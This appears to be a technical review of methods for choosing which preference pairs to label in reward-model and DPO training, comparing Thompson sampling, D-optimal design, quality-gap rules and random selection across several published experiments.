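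These results come from three runs with one small model, and the simulated labeller always preferred the summary with the higher reward. Noise is most harmful in close comparisons, so noiseless labels should, if anything, have favoured double Thompson sampling. The result suggests that Dwaracherla and colleagues' ranking of the rules depends on the setting. It doesn't directly contradict their result, because this experiment had fewer candidates and its language model learned from the selected pairs. Melikidze and colleagues later found that a variant of double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection, both for DPO and for training reward models.

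Asghari and colleagues' 2026 system selects pairs by ensemble variance, although three of the four researchers behind the Gemini Nano experiment worked on it. They explain that variance measures how informative a choice will be, but they don't mention double Thompson sampling. One possible reason for the switch is that their language model improves after every batch, so fewer of its 16 candidate responses are poor ones on which selecting by variance could waste labels. The model also trains on the selected pairs, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where variance led to a better final model. But Asghari and colleagues report no run with double Thompson sampling, so it isn't clear whether switching to variance saved them any labels.

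## Optimal experimental design

Ensemble variance, BALD and double Thompson sampling all compare the predictions of several reward models. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, instead uses a formula for how much each possible measurement would narrow down the unknown quantities. For preference pairs, the formula needs only one reward model and can score a whole batch together.

### What one label adds

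Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the politeness and accuracy of a response, and only the weights are unknown. Let d be the list of feature differences between the two responses in a pair, and p the predicted probability that the first response wins. The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely the labels determine the weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label on the pair adds

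p(1 − p) d dᵀ

to this matrix. The outer product d dᵀ is a table of every feature difference multiplied by every other, so it shows which weights the label provides information about. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label. With enough labels, the inverse of the matrix approximates the covariance of the errors in the fitted weights.

D-optimal design picks the batch that maximises the determinant of this matrix. The plausible combinations of weights form an ellipsoid whose volume is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant. G-optimal design instead minimises the largest variance of any predicted reward difference. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) uses a classical result that the two criteria have the same solution when every label is equally noisy and one can divide the labels among the pairs in any proportion.

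An example with two features shows why D-optimal design avoids repetition. In the politeness pair, the first response is two units more polite than the second and equally accurate. In the accuracy pair, the first response is two units more accurate and equally polite. Both pairs have p = 0.5, so each label adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the matrix's diagonal entry for the feature that differs. Both diagonal entries start at 1, which represents a prior assumption that the weights are not very large.

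| Labelled pairs | Politeness entry | Accuracy entry | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Politeness pair | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Politeness pair and a copy of it | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Politeness pair and accuracy pair | 2 | 2 | 4 |

After the first label, labeling the copy would raise the determinant by 1, and labeling the accuracy pair would raise it by 2. The accuracy pair would still be the better choice if its responses differed by only 1.5 units, because the determinant would then be 3.1.

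Adding a pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p) dᵀH⁻¹d, where H is the current matrix. Under the Laplace approximation, dᵀH⁻¹d is the variance of the predicted reward difference. A greedy search therefore picks the pair with the largest value of p(1 − p) times this variance, updates H, and repeats. BALD is the Bayesian counterpart of this rule.

### Large differences and close contests

The two factors in the formula often conflict. Larger feature differences provide more information, but they also tend to make the winner more predictable, which reduces p(1 − p). Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 and two responses differ only in accuracy:

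| Difference in accuracy | p | p(1 − p) | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.17 |

The information peaks at a difference of about 2.4, where the model already predicts the winner with 92% confidence, so the most useful pair is not always the one with the most uncertain result.

The conflict disappears when the feature differences cancel out. If politeness also has a weight of 1, and one response is three units more polite while the other is three units more accurate, p is 0.5. The label adds 2.25 to the entry for each feature, compared with 0.41 for a pair that differs by three units in accuracy alone. The label shows how people trade politeness against accuracy. Two responses that say the same thing also have a p of 0.5, but their label adds almost nothing because their features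 are almost identical.

Some researchers leave out p(1 − p) and consider only the features. The design then doesn't depend on any labels, so they can choose every pair before labelling starts and avoid the delays of repeated rounds. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) proposes a method of this kind. However, *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that designs without this factor are not guaranteed to be optimal, since they treat the preference model as linear.

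### Eight rules compared

Shen and colleagues tested eight rules, and two versions of D-optimal design did best. Some of the rules used only one of the two factors, so the experiment helps show whether both matter.

| Rule | What it selects |
|---|---|
| Random | Pairs without scoring them |
| Entropy | Predicted probabilities nearest one half |
| Largest reward difference | Predicted probabilities nearest 0 or 1 |
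| Design matrix | Largest determinant without p(1 − p) |
| Coreset | A subset that should give nearly the same model as all the data |
| BatchBALD | Largest joint information gain |
| D-optimal | Largest determinant with p(1 − p) |
| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, including information from earlier labels |

Shen and colleagues used responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their reward model was a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, trained on fixed embeddings of the prompts and responses. They used the output of its last hidden layer as the features.

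Each reward model was tested on 2,000 new prompts, with 500 responses per prompt. One measure was the rank correlation between the model's ordering of the 500 responses and the simulated labeller's. The other was the reward the labeller gave to the response the model ranked first.

Both D-optimal versions did better than the entropy rule, which uses only p, and the design-matrix rule, which uses only the features. This suggests that p and the features both help. But Shen and colleagues reported the results as learning curves and did not report how many labels the D-optimal versions saved over random selection. As in the Gemini Nano experiment, the same simulated labeller supplied the labels and judged the results.

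Both D-optimal rules worked better with smaller batches, which let the researchers update p and the features more often. The extra updates require little computation, since retraining the small network on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes.

In each round, Shen and colleagues used the rules to choose from a random 20,000 of the possible pairs. With so many pairs, finding the batch with the largest determinant is impractical, so they used an approximation. They calculated how strongly each pair affects the determinant when the whole pool is included, then favoured the pairs with the largest effects. This gives lower scores to pairs in directions that many other pairs cover. But two copies of a pair get the same score, and selecting one doesn't lower the score of the other. The approximation therefore loses some of the protection against repetition shown in the two-feature example, and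 a greedy search might do better.

Letting the rules compare responses to different prompts improved all eight in most cases, and the entropy rule gained the most. A simulated labeller can easily make such comparisons because it gives every response a score. People might find it much harder to say whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax.

### Labelling only while the winner is in doubt

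Zhao and Jun argue for labelling pairs whose winner is still in doubt. They apply this argument to D-optimal and G-optimal design, which reduce uncertainty about reward differences whether or not that uncertainty affects which response wins. They would stop labelling a pair once the confidence interval for its reward difference excludes zero.

Suppose the estimated difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.5 ± 1 for another. A rule that picks the widest interval would choose the first pair, although its winner is already clear. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* uses a rule of this type. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule instead scores a pair by

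w − |r̂₁ − r̂₂|

where w is half the width of the interval and r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the predicted rewards. The scores are −1 and 0.5, so it chooses the second pair.

They prove that the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than the G-optimal method in a simple case. There are 100 pairs, each depending on its own weight, so a label on one pair gives no information about the others. The true reward difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. The number of labels needed to establish a winner scales with the inverse square of this difference, so the last pair needs about 100 times as many as each of the others. The G-optimal method spreads its labels almost evenly until the hardest pair is settled, which takes on the order of 10,000 labels. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of 200. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

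About half of those 200 labels go to the single near-tie, where choosing the wrong response would lower the reward by only 0.1. This makes sense if every wrong prediction counts equally, but less so if the reward model will be used to train a language model, because confusing two almost equally good responses then does little harm. In real data, pairs also share features, so labels on easy pairs can improve predictions on hard ones.

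Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on human choices from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They kept a small Gemma 2 model frozen and trained only a linear reward head on its features. Each batch had 50 pairs, and they averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and two other rules. They report the accuracies only as plots and don't state how many labels the rule saved compared with random selection.

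D-optimal design did well early but later fell behind, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up with the greedy rule. Zhao and Jun attribute this to D-optimal design not using the labels, but the version they describe uses them to estimate p(1 − p). A likelier explanation is that this factor varies too little to have much effect on which pairs are chosen, since it falls only from 0.25 to 0.21 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

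In a second test, each reward model picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. The greedy rule did better on average than all five alternatives, including random selection, at each of three label counts. Its advantage over D-optimal design was comparatively small, and some confidence intervals in the test included zero.

These results only partly agree with Shen and colleagues' results on data from the same source. Different measures may explain some of the disagreement. Ranking 500 responses requires accurate weights in many directions, which D-optimal design aims for, whereas Zhao and Jun's first test counts only correct winners.

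### Versions for DPO

DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs, but it still implies a reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, a response's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model, where β is a constant that limits how far training moves the model. In *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that this reward is linear in the model's last-hidden-layer features. A label then adds β²p(1 − p) d dᵀ to the information matrix, and they select pairs greedily. To reduce computation, they consider only 256 random candidates at each step and re-estimate p only when the number of labels reaches a power of two.

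They tested this on Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 with 5,000 pairs from the Nectar preference dataset. At larger label counts, their method and random selection were both among the best three of the five methods, but there was no clear ordering by accuracy. They suggest that many of the responses were too similar in quality to distinguish reliably.

The small pool also limited how much the methods could differ. With 4,096 labels, each method had used 82% of the pairs, so any two methods shared at least 78% of their selected pairs. Accuracy was measured on all 5,000 pairs, including those used for training.

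A second version did better. In a test with image features, it needed less than a quarter as many training pairs as random selection, but it first used all 65,536 labels to estimate p. It can therefore reduce the number of existing labels used for training, but not the number that must be collected.

In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the reward is linear in the last layer. They use gradients as features, which measure how the implied reward would change if each of the language model's weights changed slightly. To reduce computation, they calculate gradients only for a small set of added weights and compress them to 8,192 numbers. They select the pair with the largest dᵀV⁻¹d, where V is the sum of d dᵀ over the pairs already selected, without the factor p(1 − p). They also scale every gradient to the same length, because its size depends partly on the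 response's length. Scaling improved the results on WebGPT questions but made little difference on Reddit summaries.

In each round, Lin and colleagues selected 50 of 3,000 newly generated pairs for a simulated labeller. With their method, responses from the trained Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B models generally received higher rewards than with random selection. They plotted the difference but did not report how many labels their method saved, and they note that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models. In one test, the methods performed almost equally by the last round.

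### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees require that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reward is exactly linear in the chosen features, and that the features and weights are bounded. Kveton and colleagues also assume that the pool is diverse enough for the remaining pairs to be about as informative as those already used, but they give no upper bound for the constant that measures this.

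Even where the assumptions hold, a guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Kveton and colleagues prove a bound on the largest error in a predicted reward difference that is roughly proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of features and n the number of labels. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is 64 with 4,096 features and 4,096 labels, but the size limits they assume already keep the error below 2. The bound falls below 1 only after about 17 million labels, so it can't explain any gain seen with a few thousand.

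The confidence intervals that Zhao and Jun use are valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the labels. Their main algorithm, which has a guarantee that the greedy rule lacks, chooses pairs based on earlier labels, so it ends by collecting a new label for every pair it selected. This doubles the number of labels needed after the initial stage. Their practical version skips this step and uses all the labels it has collected.

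The most serious difficulty arises when training changes the features. Suppose many labels have established the weight of a feature that measures accuracy. If further training turns that feature into a measure of length, the uncertainty calculated from the old matrix stays low, although nobody has tested how people value length. Lin and colleagues recalculate the matrix for the old pairs with the new features, but this still assumes that the current features are correct. The rule can therefore skip pairs whose labels would help the network learn something its features miss, as can an ensemble whose members all make the same error.

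Zhao and Jun freeze the language model, which keeps the features fixed but also prevents the reward model from learning better ones. Shen and colleagues retrain the layers that produce their features, so the guarantees for fixed features don't apply. They suspect that their method works because the language model's embeddings are already close to the features a linear reward needs. For *ActiveDPO*, Lin and colleagues rely on a theory of very wide neural networks, whose gradients barely change during training. Their proof covers fully connected networks, and they acknowledge that a result it needs remains unproven for transformers, which language models use.

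## Choosing pairs by the expected gap in quality

Most of the rules so far avoid pairs with an obvious winner, and even under D-optimal design a pair counts for less once its winner is nearly certain. Some researchers instead label the pairs with the largest quality gap, which is the predicted difference in reward between the two responses. The labels on these pairs are rarely surprising, but DPO also trains on the responses themselves, and a good response paired with a bad one may be better training data than two that are hard to tell apart.

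### Entropy and implicit rewards

An early rule of this kind came from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. It works in two steps. The first step ranks prompts by the entropy of the language model's responses, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many different responses. Muldrew and colleagues estimated it by sampling eight responses and averaging their negative log-probabilities. For the highest-ranked prompts, the model then writes two responses each, and the second step scores each pair by

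|r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|

where r̂ is the reward that DPO implies. The 128 pairs with the largest differences go to the labeller, in this case GPT-4. After each batch, Muldrew and colleagues trained the model again from its original weights on all the labels so far.

They tested the two steps together and separately, with nine random seeds. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 had to complete film reviews positively, and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model had to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 also judged the results, comparing the reviews with the original model's and the summaries with human-written ones.

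| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Gap only | Entropy and gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The gap rule alone beat random selection by 1 to 6 points in every row. Entropy alone was little better than random selection, and adding it to the gap rule gave no consistent benefit, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the gap by itself. On the film reviews, the gap rule reached 82% with 256 labels. Based on interpolation between the nearest results, random selection would have needed about 450, so the gap rule saved roughly 43% of the labels. On the summaries, random selection did not reach the gap rule's 58% even with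 512 labels, but the standard errors are about one point, so the evidence for a saving is weaker there.

With only the first 128 labels, all the rules performed about equally. The gap rule could hardly have done better than the others at that stage, because DPO's implicit reward compares the trained model with the original. The two are identical before training, so every gap is zero.

Muldrew and colleagues expected large gaps to reveal pairs on which the model is confidently wrong, and they found many such errors among the selected pairs, but it isn't clear that these errors explain the gain. If the model gives one response a 95% chance of winning, the label's pull on the predicted difference is 0.95 when the labeller picks the other response and 0.05 when the labeller agrees. The average pull therefore exceeds the 0.5 of an evenly matched pair only if more than half of these confident predictions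 are wrong. Retraining from the original weights also resets every implicit reward to zero, so each pair starts with a pull of 0.5 anyway. A simpler explanation is that the responses in these pairs differ more, which makes them better examples to learn from.

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) used the rule as a comparator but describes it as selecting the pairs with the smallest difference in implicit reward, whereas the original selects those with the largest. In tests on two language models over four rounds of labelling, the reversed rule beat random selection after every round on grade-school mathematics and physics, but did worse than random selection after every round on competition mathematics. If the code matches the description, a rule can beat random selection without favouring pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, at least on problems with one correct answer.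 *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) retested the rule in its original direction and found no consistent gain over random selection.

### The delta learning hypothesis

A stronger argument for large gaps came from experiments on what DPO learns from a pair. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a preference pair can improve a language model even if the model already writes better responses than both in the pair. One response only has to be better than the other, because the model can learn the direction of the difference and keep improving beyond the better response.

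The first test of this hypothesis used something easy to count, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When both responses in a pair had three headings, the average hardly changed. The example supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can amplify a small difference far too much.

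Geng and colleagues then varied the size of the gap in overall quality. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always treated the larger model's response as the preferred one. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The larger the average gap between the two models, the more an eight-billion-parameter model gained from DPO, until the gains levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 points. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model left the trained model worse than before.

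These datasets needed no preference labelling, because the larger model's response was assumed to be the better one. GPT-4o agreed with that assumption on 80.5% of the pairs from the three-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models.

### A likely best against a likely worst

Melikidze and colleagues turned the hypothesis into two acquisition functions that choose from a candidate set. Both use an ensemble to give each response a range of plausible rewards, which extends β standard deviations above and below the members' mean prediction. β is set to 1 or 2.

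Double reverse Thompson sampling draws a reward for each response uniformly at random from that response's range and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws new rewards and takes the response with the lowest. If both picks are the same response, it repeats the second draw.

In the example with responses A to F and β = 1, the ranges are 2 to 3 for A and B, and −4 to −1 for C and D. E and F have a reward of exactly 1 because the members agree about them. The first draw therefore always selects A or B and the second always selects C or D, so A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D are equally likely. The ensemble gives A or B about a 98% or 99% chance of winning these comparisons. These pairs score low under BALD, with an expected information gain of at most 0.015 nats, compared with 0.50 for C–D and 0.11 for A–B.

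The other rule, DeltaUCB, involves no random draws. It picks the pair with the largest

σ(u₁ − l₂)

where u₁ is the upper end of the first response's range and l₂ the lower end of the second's. This is the probability that the first response wins under the most favourable assumptions. The rule therefore pairs the response that could be the best with the one that could be the worst. A response with a predicted reward of −1 and a range of ±4 would be the weaker half of the pair ahead of one at −3 with a range of ±1, because its reward could be as low as −5. Uncertainty still matters in both rules, but only as a reason to think that the gap might be large.

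### The comparison in ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues compared these rules with earlier ones on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Thirty open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered each prompt. In each round, the acquisition function chose one pair of answers for each of 64 prompts. The ensemble consisted of 20 small heads on a frozen language model.

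The large language model Qwen3 235B labelled the pairs. It scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average was marked as preferred. Once a rule had selected a pair for every prompt, the researchers trained two models on the resulting dataset, both starting from an eight-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 that had not yet been trained on preference data. They trained one with DPO and tested it on four benchmarks, covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general requests. The other was a reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2.

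The comparison also included random selection, double Thompson sampling and InfoMax. InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range of possible win probabilities, so it resembles selection by ensemble variance. Two other methods, MaxMin and DeltaQwen, did not use the ensemble. MaxMin used the judge's scores for all 30 responses to pair the best with the worst. DeltaQwen followed Geng and colleagues in always treating the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as better than the response from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

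| Rule | Gain of DPO model | Gain of reward model | Judge's score for preferred response | Judge's score for rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
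| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

The gains are relative to the starting model, which averaged 0.506 on the four benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, the two gap rules clearly beat random selection for DPO, while InfoMax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection. For reward models, InfoMax was about level with random selection and double Thompson sampling was worse.

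The advantage for DPO is much better established than the one for reward models. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated their two rules with five random seeds, the average gains were lower than those in the table:

| Rule | DPO model, five seeds | Reward model, five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.114 | +0.277 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.101 | +0.282 |

The DPO gains are still more than twice that of random selection, but the reward-model gains are about the same as random selection's +0.278.

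Tuning is one likely reason for the drop. For each ensemble-based rule, the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings and chose the one with the best final benchmark scores, separately for DPO and reward models. Random selection had none of these settings to tune. The reward-model scores for double reverse Thompson sampling had a standard deviation of 0.025 across seeds. With that much noise, the best of 12 equally good settings would beat their average by about 0.04 by chance, which is more than the rule's lead over random selection in the main comparison. The repeated runs may also have used the settings tuned for DPO, which would put their reward models at a disadvantage.

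Results on three other sets of prompts suggest that DeltaUCB does help reward models a little. It beat random selection by 0.023 to 0.039 on each set, though one included the UltraFeedback prompts. Double reverse Thompson sampling was ahead on two of the three. For DPO, both rules gained at least twice as much as random selection on every set.

Much of the DPO gain comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges responses to general requests. Excluding it from the average reduces double reverse Thompson sampling's lead over random selection in the main comparison from 0.081 to 0.047.

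The measured label saving was also larger for DPO than for reward models. DPO produced a better model with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either gap rule than with 60,000 random pairs, a saving of 83% to 92%. But the target was low, since the 60,000 random pairs had improved the model by only 0.046. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on the full UltraFeedback dataset with its original pairs, a saving of about a third. This second saving is relative to the full dataset, not to random selection.

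### Are the labels needed at all?

DeltaQwen achieved the largest DPO gain in the comparison and used no preference labels, so it is a strong choice for saving labels when running DPO on ordinary prompts. The result also suggests that the gap rules work for DPO mainly because of which responses they pair, and that the labeller's choice between them adds little.

Melikidze and colleagues did not test whether the judge's labels were needed on the pairs selected by double reverse Thompson sampling. One test would be to train on those pairs with the ensemble's predicted winner in place of the judge's. If the DPO model were just as good, the labels on those pairs would have been mostly unnecessary, though the ensemble would still need some labels to make its predictions.

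The ensemble also started with a considerable advantage because its heads used the features of Skywork Reward V2, a public reward model already trained on preference data. The heads began with random weights, but features that capture what people like make it much easier to tell good responses from bad ones after a few rounds. The count of 5,000 to 10,000 labels excludes the labels used to train that reward model, so a developer working in a field without such a model might save less.

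Reward models seem to need varied training pairs as well as a reliable gap in quality. DeltaQwen's reward model gained only 0.100, far less than with random selection. All its training pairs came from the same two language models, so it could fit them by learning to recognise the larger model's style. Melikidze and colleagues also attribute the small gain to a lack of variety, and say the strong result for random selection suggests that diversity matters more than quality gaps for training reward models.

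### Why two strong answers teach little

As designed, double Thompson sampling selected high-scoring responses. Its preferred responses scored 4.86 on average, higher than those of either gap rule. More importantly, its rejected responses scored 4.58, compared with about 2 for the gap rules.

When both responses are this good, the label depends on small details, such as slightly greater length or more careful wording, and another judge might reverse it. DPO's loss doesn't include the size of the judged difference, so a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 3. A dataset of closely scored pairs therefore trains the model on many small, inconsistent distinctions. When one response scores 4.75 and the other 1.97, they probably differ in correctness or relevance, and those differences are consistent across many prompts.

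DPO can also harm a model by making a good rejected response less likely. In Geng and colleagues' unsuccessful pairings of large models, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell during training. They suspect that this is especially damaging when both responses are much better than the model can write itself, because it then learns to avoid good behaviour. The same may have happened with double Thompson sampling, which mostly picked responses from large recent models to train an eight-billion-parameter model.

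Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) make this argument mathematically for whole prompts in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. They define a prompt's preference variance as the variance of the predicted win probability across pairs of its responses. Unlike ensemble variance, it comes from a single reward model and measures how unequal the responses are. They prove that the average DPO update on a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. When the responses are all about equally good, a single label still moves the model, but the opposite label is almost as likely, so the updates largely cancel out.

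This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that prompts with unequal responses produce useful updates. It also isn't a reason to choose prompts by the largest gap between any two responses. If one of five responses is terrible and the other four are equally good, the largest gap is wide, but six of the ten pairs are ties. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance gave win rates 1 to 2 points higher than training on the half with the largest gaps. This held for two datasets and three reward models.

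Guo and colleagues also trained a model on existing UltraFeedback labels for only the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance. It won 37.0% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while the best result from a model trained on all the labels was 36.5%. This comparison did not include a model trained on a random 10% of prompts, so it is unclear how much the selection helped. The paper describes the UltraFeedback labels as human, but they came from language models.

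### Unequal candidates and a consistent judge

The gap rules need candidates of very different quality. Melikidze and colleagues repeated double reverse Thompson sampling with smaller groups of language models:

| Source of the candidates | Gain of DPO model |
|---|---|
| All 30 models | +0.112 |
| The 15 largest | +0.017 |
| The 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| The 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

When the candidates came from only the 15 largest models, the gain was smaller than with random selection from all 30. If every candidate is good, there are no large gaps to select. Developers who sample all their candidates from one language model, as in most of the earlier experiments, may have a similar problem. They could add responses from weaker models, but that would change the pool of candidates as well as which pairs people label.

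The judge's effect is harder to assess. It scored each response separately, so its choices contained no contradictions or cycles. People are less consistent, particularly when they see only a slight difference, as in the small experiment with repeated judgements. The noise in human labels would therefore probably hurt double Thompson sampling more than the gap rules, and might well leave the ranking for DPO unchanged.

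What the models learned might not hold up as well. The judge agreed with people on 62.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and several of the 30 candidates came from its own model family. Results can also depend on the labeller in ways that a benchmark doesn't predict. One Skywork reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the judge, but in early experiments, using it as the labeller made the DPO models considerably worse.

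The choice of training algorithm mattered at least as much as the choice of pairs. Melikidze and colleagues used the same datasets with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that also train the language model directly on preference pairs:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
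| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

Training with SimPO on random pairs gave a better model than training with DPO on pairs chosen by any rule. Double reverse Thompson sampling's lead over random selection fell from 0.081 with DPO to 0.015 with SimPO, a lead no larger than the standard deviation between seeds. The gap rules still reached their best results with far fewer pairs than random selection, so they may save labels even where they don't improve the final model.

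### Beside the earlier experiments

These results don't necessarily contradict double Thompson sampling's success in the Gemini Nano experiment, because the two experiments measured different things. Dwaracherla and colleagues used their reward model only to pick the best of a set of existing responses. Melikidze and colleagues trained DPO models to write better responses, and tested their reward models on a general benchmark. In Liu and colleagues' DPO experiment, which is more similar to Melikidze and colleagues', double Thompson sampling also did poorly, producing the worst final model of the three rules tested.

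The rules also differed in how they sampled rewards. Dwaracherla and colleagues drew one ensemble member and used its predictions for all the responses. Melikidze and colleagues drew each response's reward independently from its range, which ignores any correlation between the rewards.

InfoMax has the same weakness. Suppose one ensemble member predicts rewards of 5 and 4 for two responses, and another predicts −5 and −6. Both put the first response ahead by 1, so the ensemble variance is zero. But InfoMax compares the top of one response's reward range with the bottom of the other's, so it scores the pair as if either response could win by a wide margin. A penalty in training kept the members' rewards centred near zero, which limits this problem but may not remove it. InfoMax's poor DPO result is therefore weaker evidence against ensemble variance than it appears.

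The mixture of candidates probably mattered more. InfoMax mostly chose responses from small, older models. These were sometimes good and often bad, so the ensemble's predictions were more uncertain for them than for responses from large, recent models, which were reliably good. As a result, the preferred responses in InfoMax's pairs scored lower than those from any other rule, much as ensemble variance picks C–D in the running example. Asghari and colleagues drew all their candidates from one model, so the selection could not favor weaker models.

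Earlier tests on reward models give little support for choosing the pairs with the largest expected gap. This rule did worse than D-optimal design in Shen and colleagues' comparison, and Melo and colleagues had mixed results with a related rule. Both experiments trained reward models on candidates less varied than the output of 30 language models, and neither used the pairs for DPO.

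## Why random selection is hard to beat

The gap rules improved DPO when the candidates came from 30 language models of very different quality. Oh and colleagues tested an earlier gap rule, Muldrew and colleagues' combination of entropy and quality gap, on candidates from only the model they were training, and found no consistent improvement over random selection.

### Online DPO with modern language models

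In online DPO, the model writes candidate responses, a judge labels the selected pairs, and the model trains on them before writing more. Oh and colleagues used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B). They took 10,000 examples each for harmlessness and helpfulness from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data, and another 10,000 from UltraFeedback. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then ran 625 steps of online DPO. Both selection methods had the same number of labels.

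The judges were DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger reward model; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three versions of GPT-5. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to one from the same model before DPO. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, each run with three random seeds.

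| Judge | Combinations | Random selection ahead | Random selection's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 7.6 points |
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 4.5 points |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | −0.5 points |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | −7.5 points |

In five of the ten combinations where the active rule led, it led by 3 points or less. In the other five, random selection's win rates had a standard deviation of about 20 points or more across seeds, so a single bad run could account for much of the lead.

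The results are clearer with GPT-5 judges, where random selection beat the active rule. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85% with random selection and 66% with the active rule, with standard deviations of about 1 point. On UltraFeedback, random selection raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate to between 53% and 58%, while the active rule left it at 49% to 52%, about where it started.

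The active rule also took 181 seconds for each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random selection, because it needs extra candidates and has to score them.

The main exception is general ability, which Oh and colleagues measured as average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with the Beaver judge, its accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points with random selection and by +0.06 ± 0.36 with the active rule. The random-selection figures are consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two hardly changing. With DeBERTa as the judge, the changes were −12.35 ± 14.08 with random selection and −0.39 ± 0.84 with the active rule.

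In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, while the win rate rose above 70%. A high win rate from a weak judge is therefore poor evidence that a model has improved.

The active rule didn't always prevent collapses. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with the active rule, all on UltraFeedback. If each case reflects one bad run, then six of 81 runs collapsed with random selection and three of 81 with the active rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

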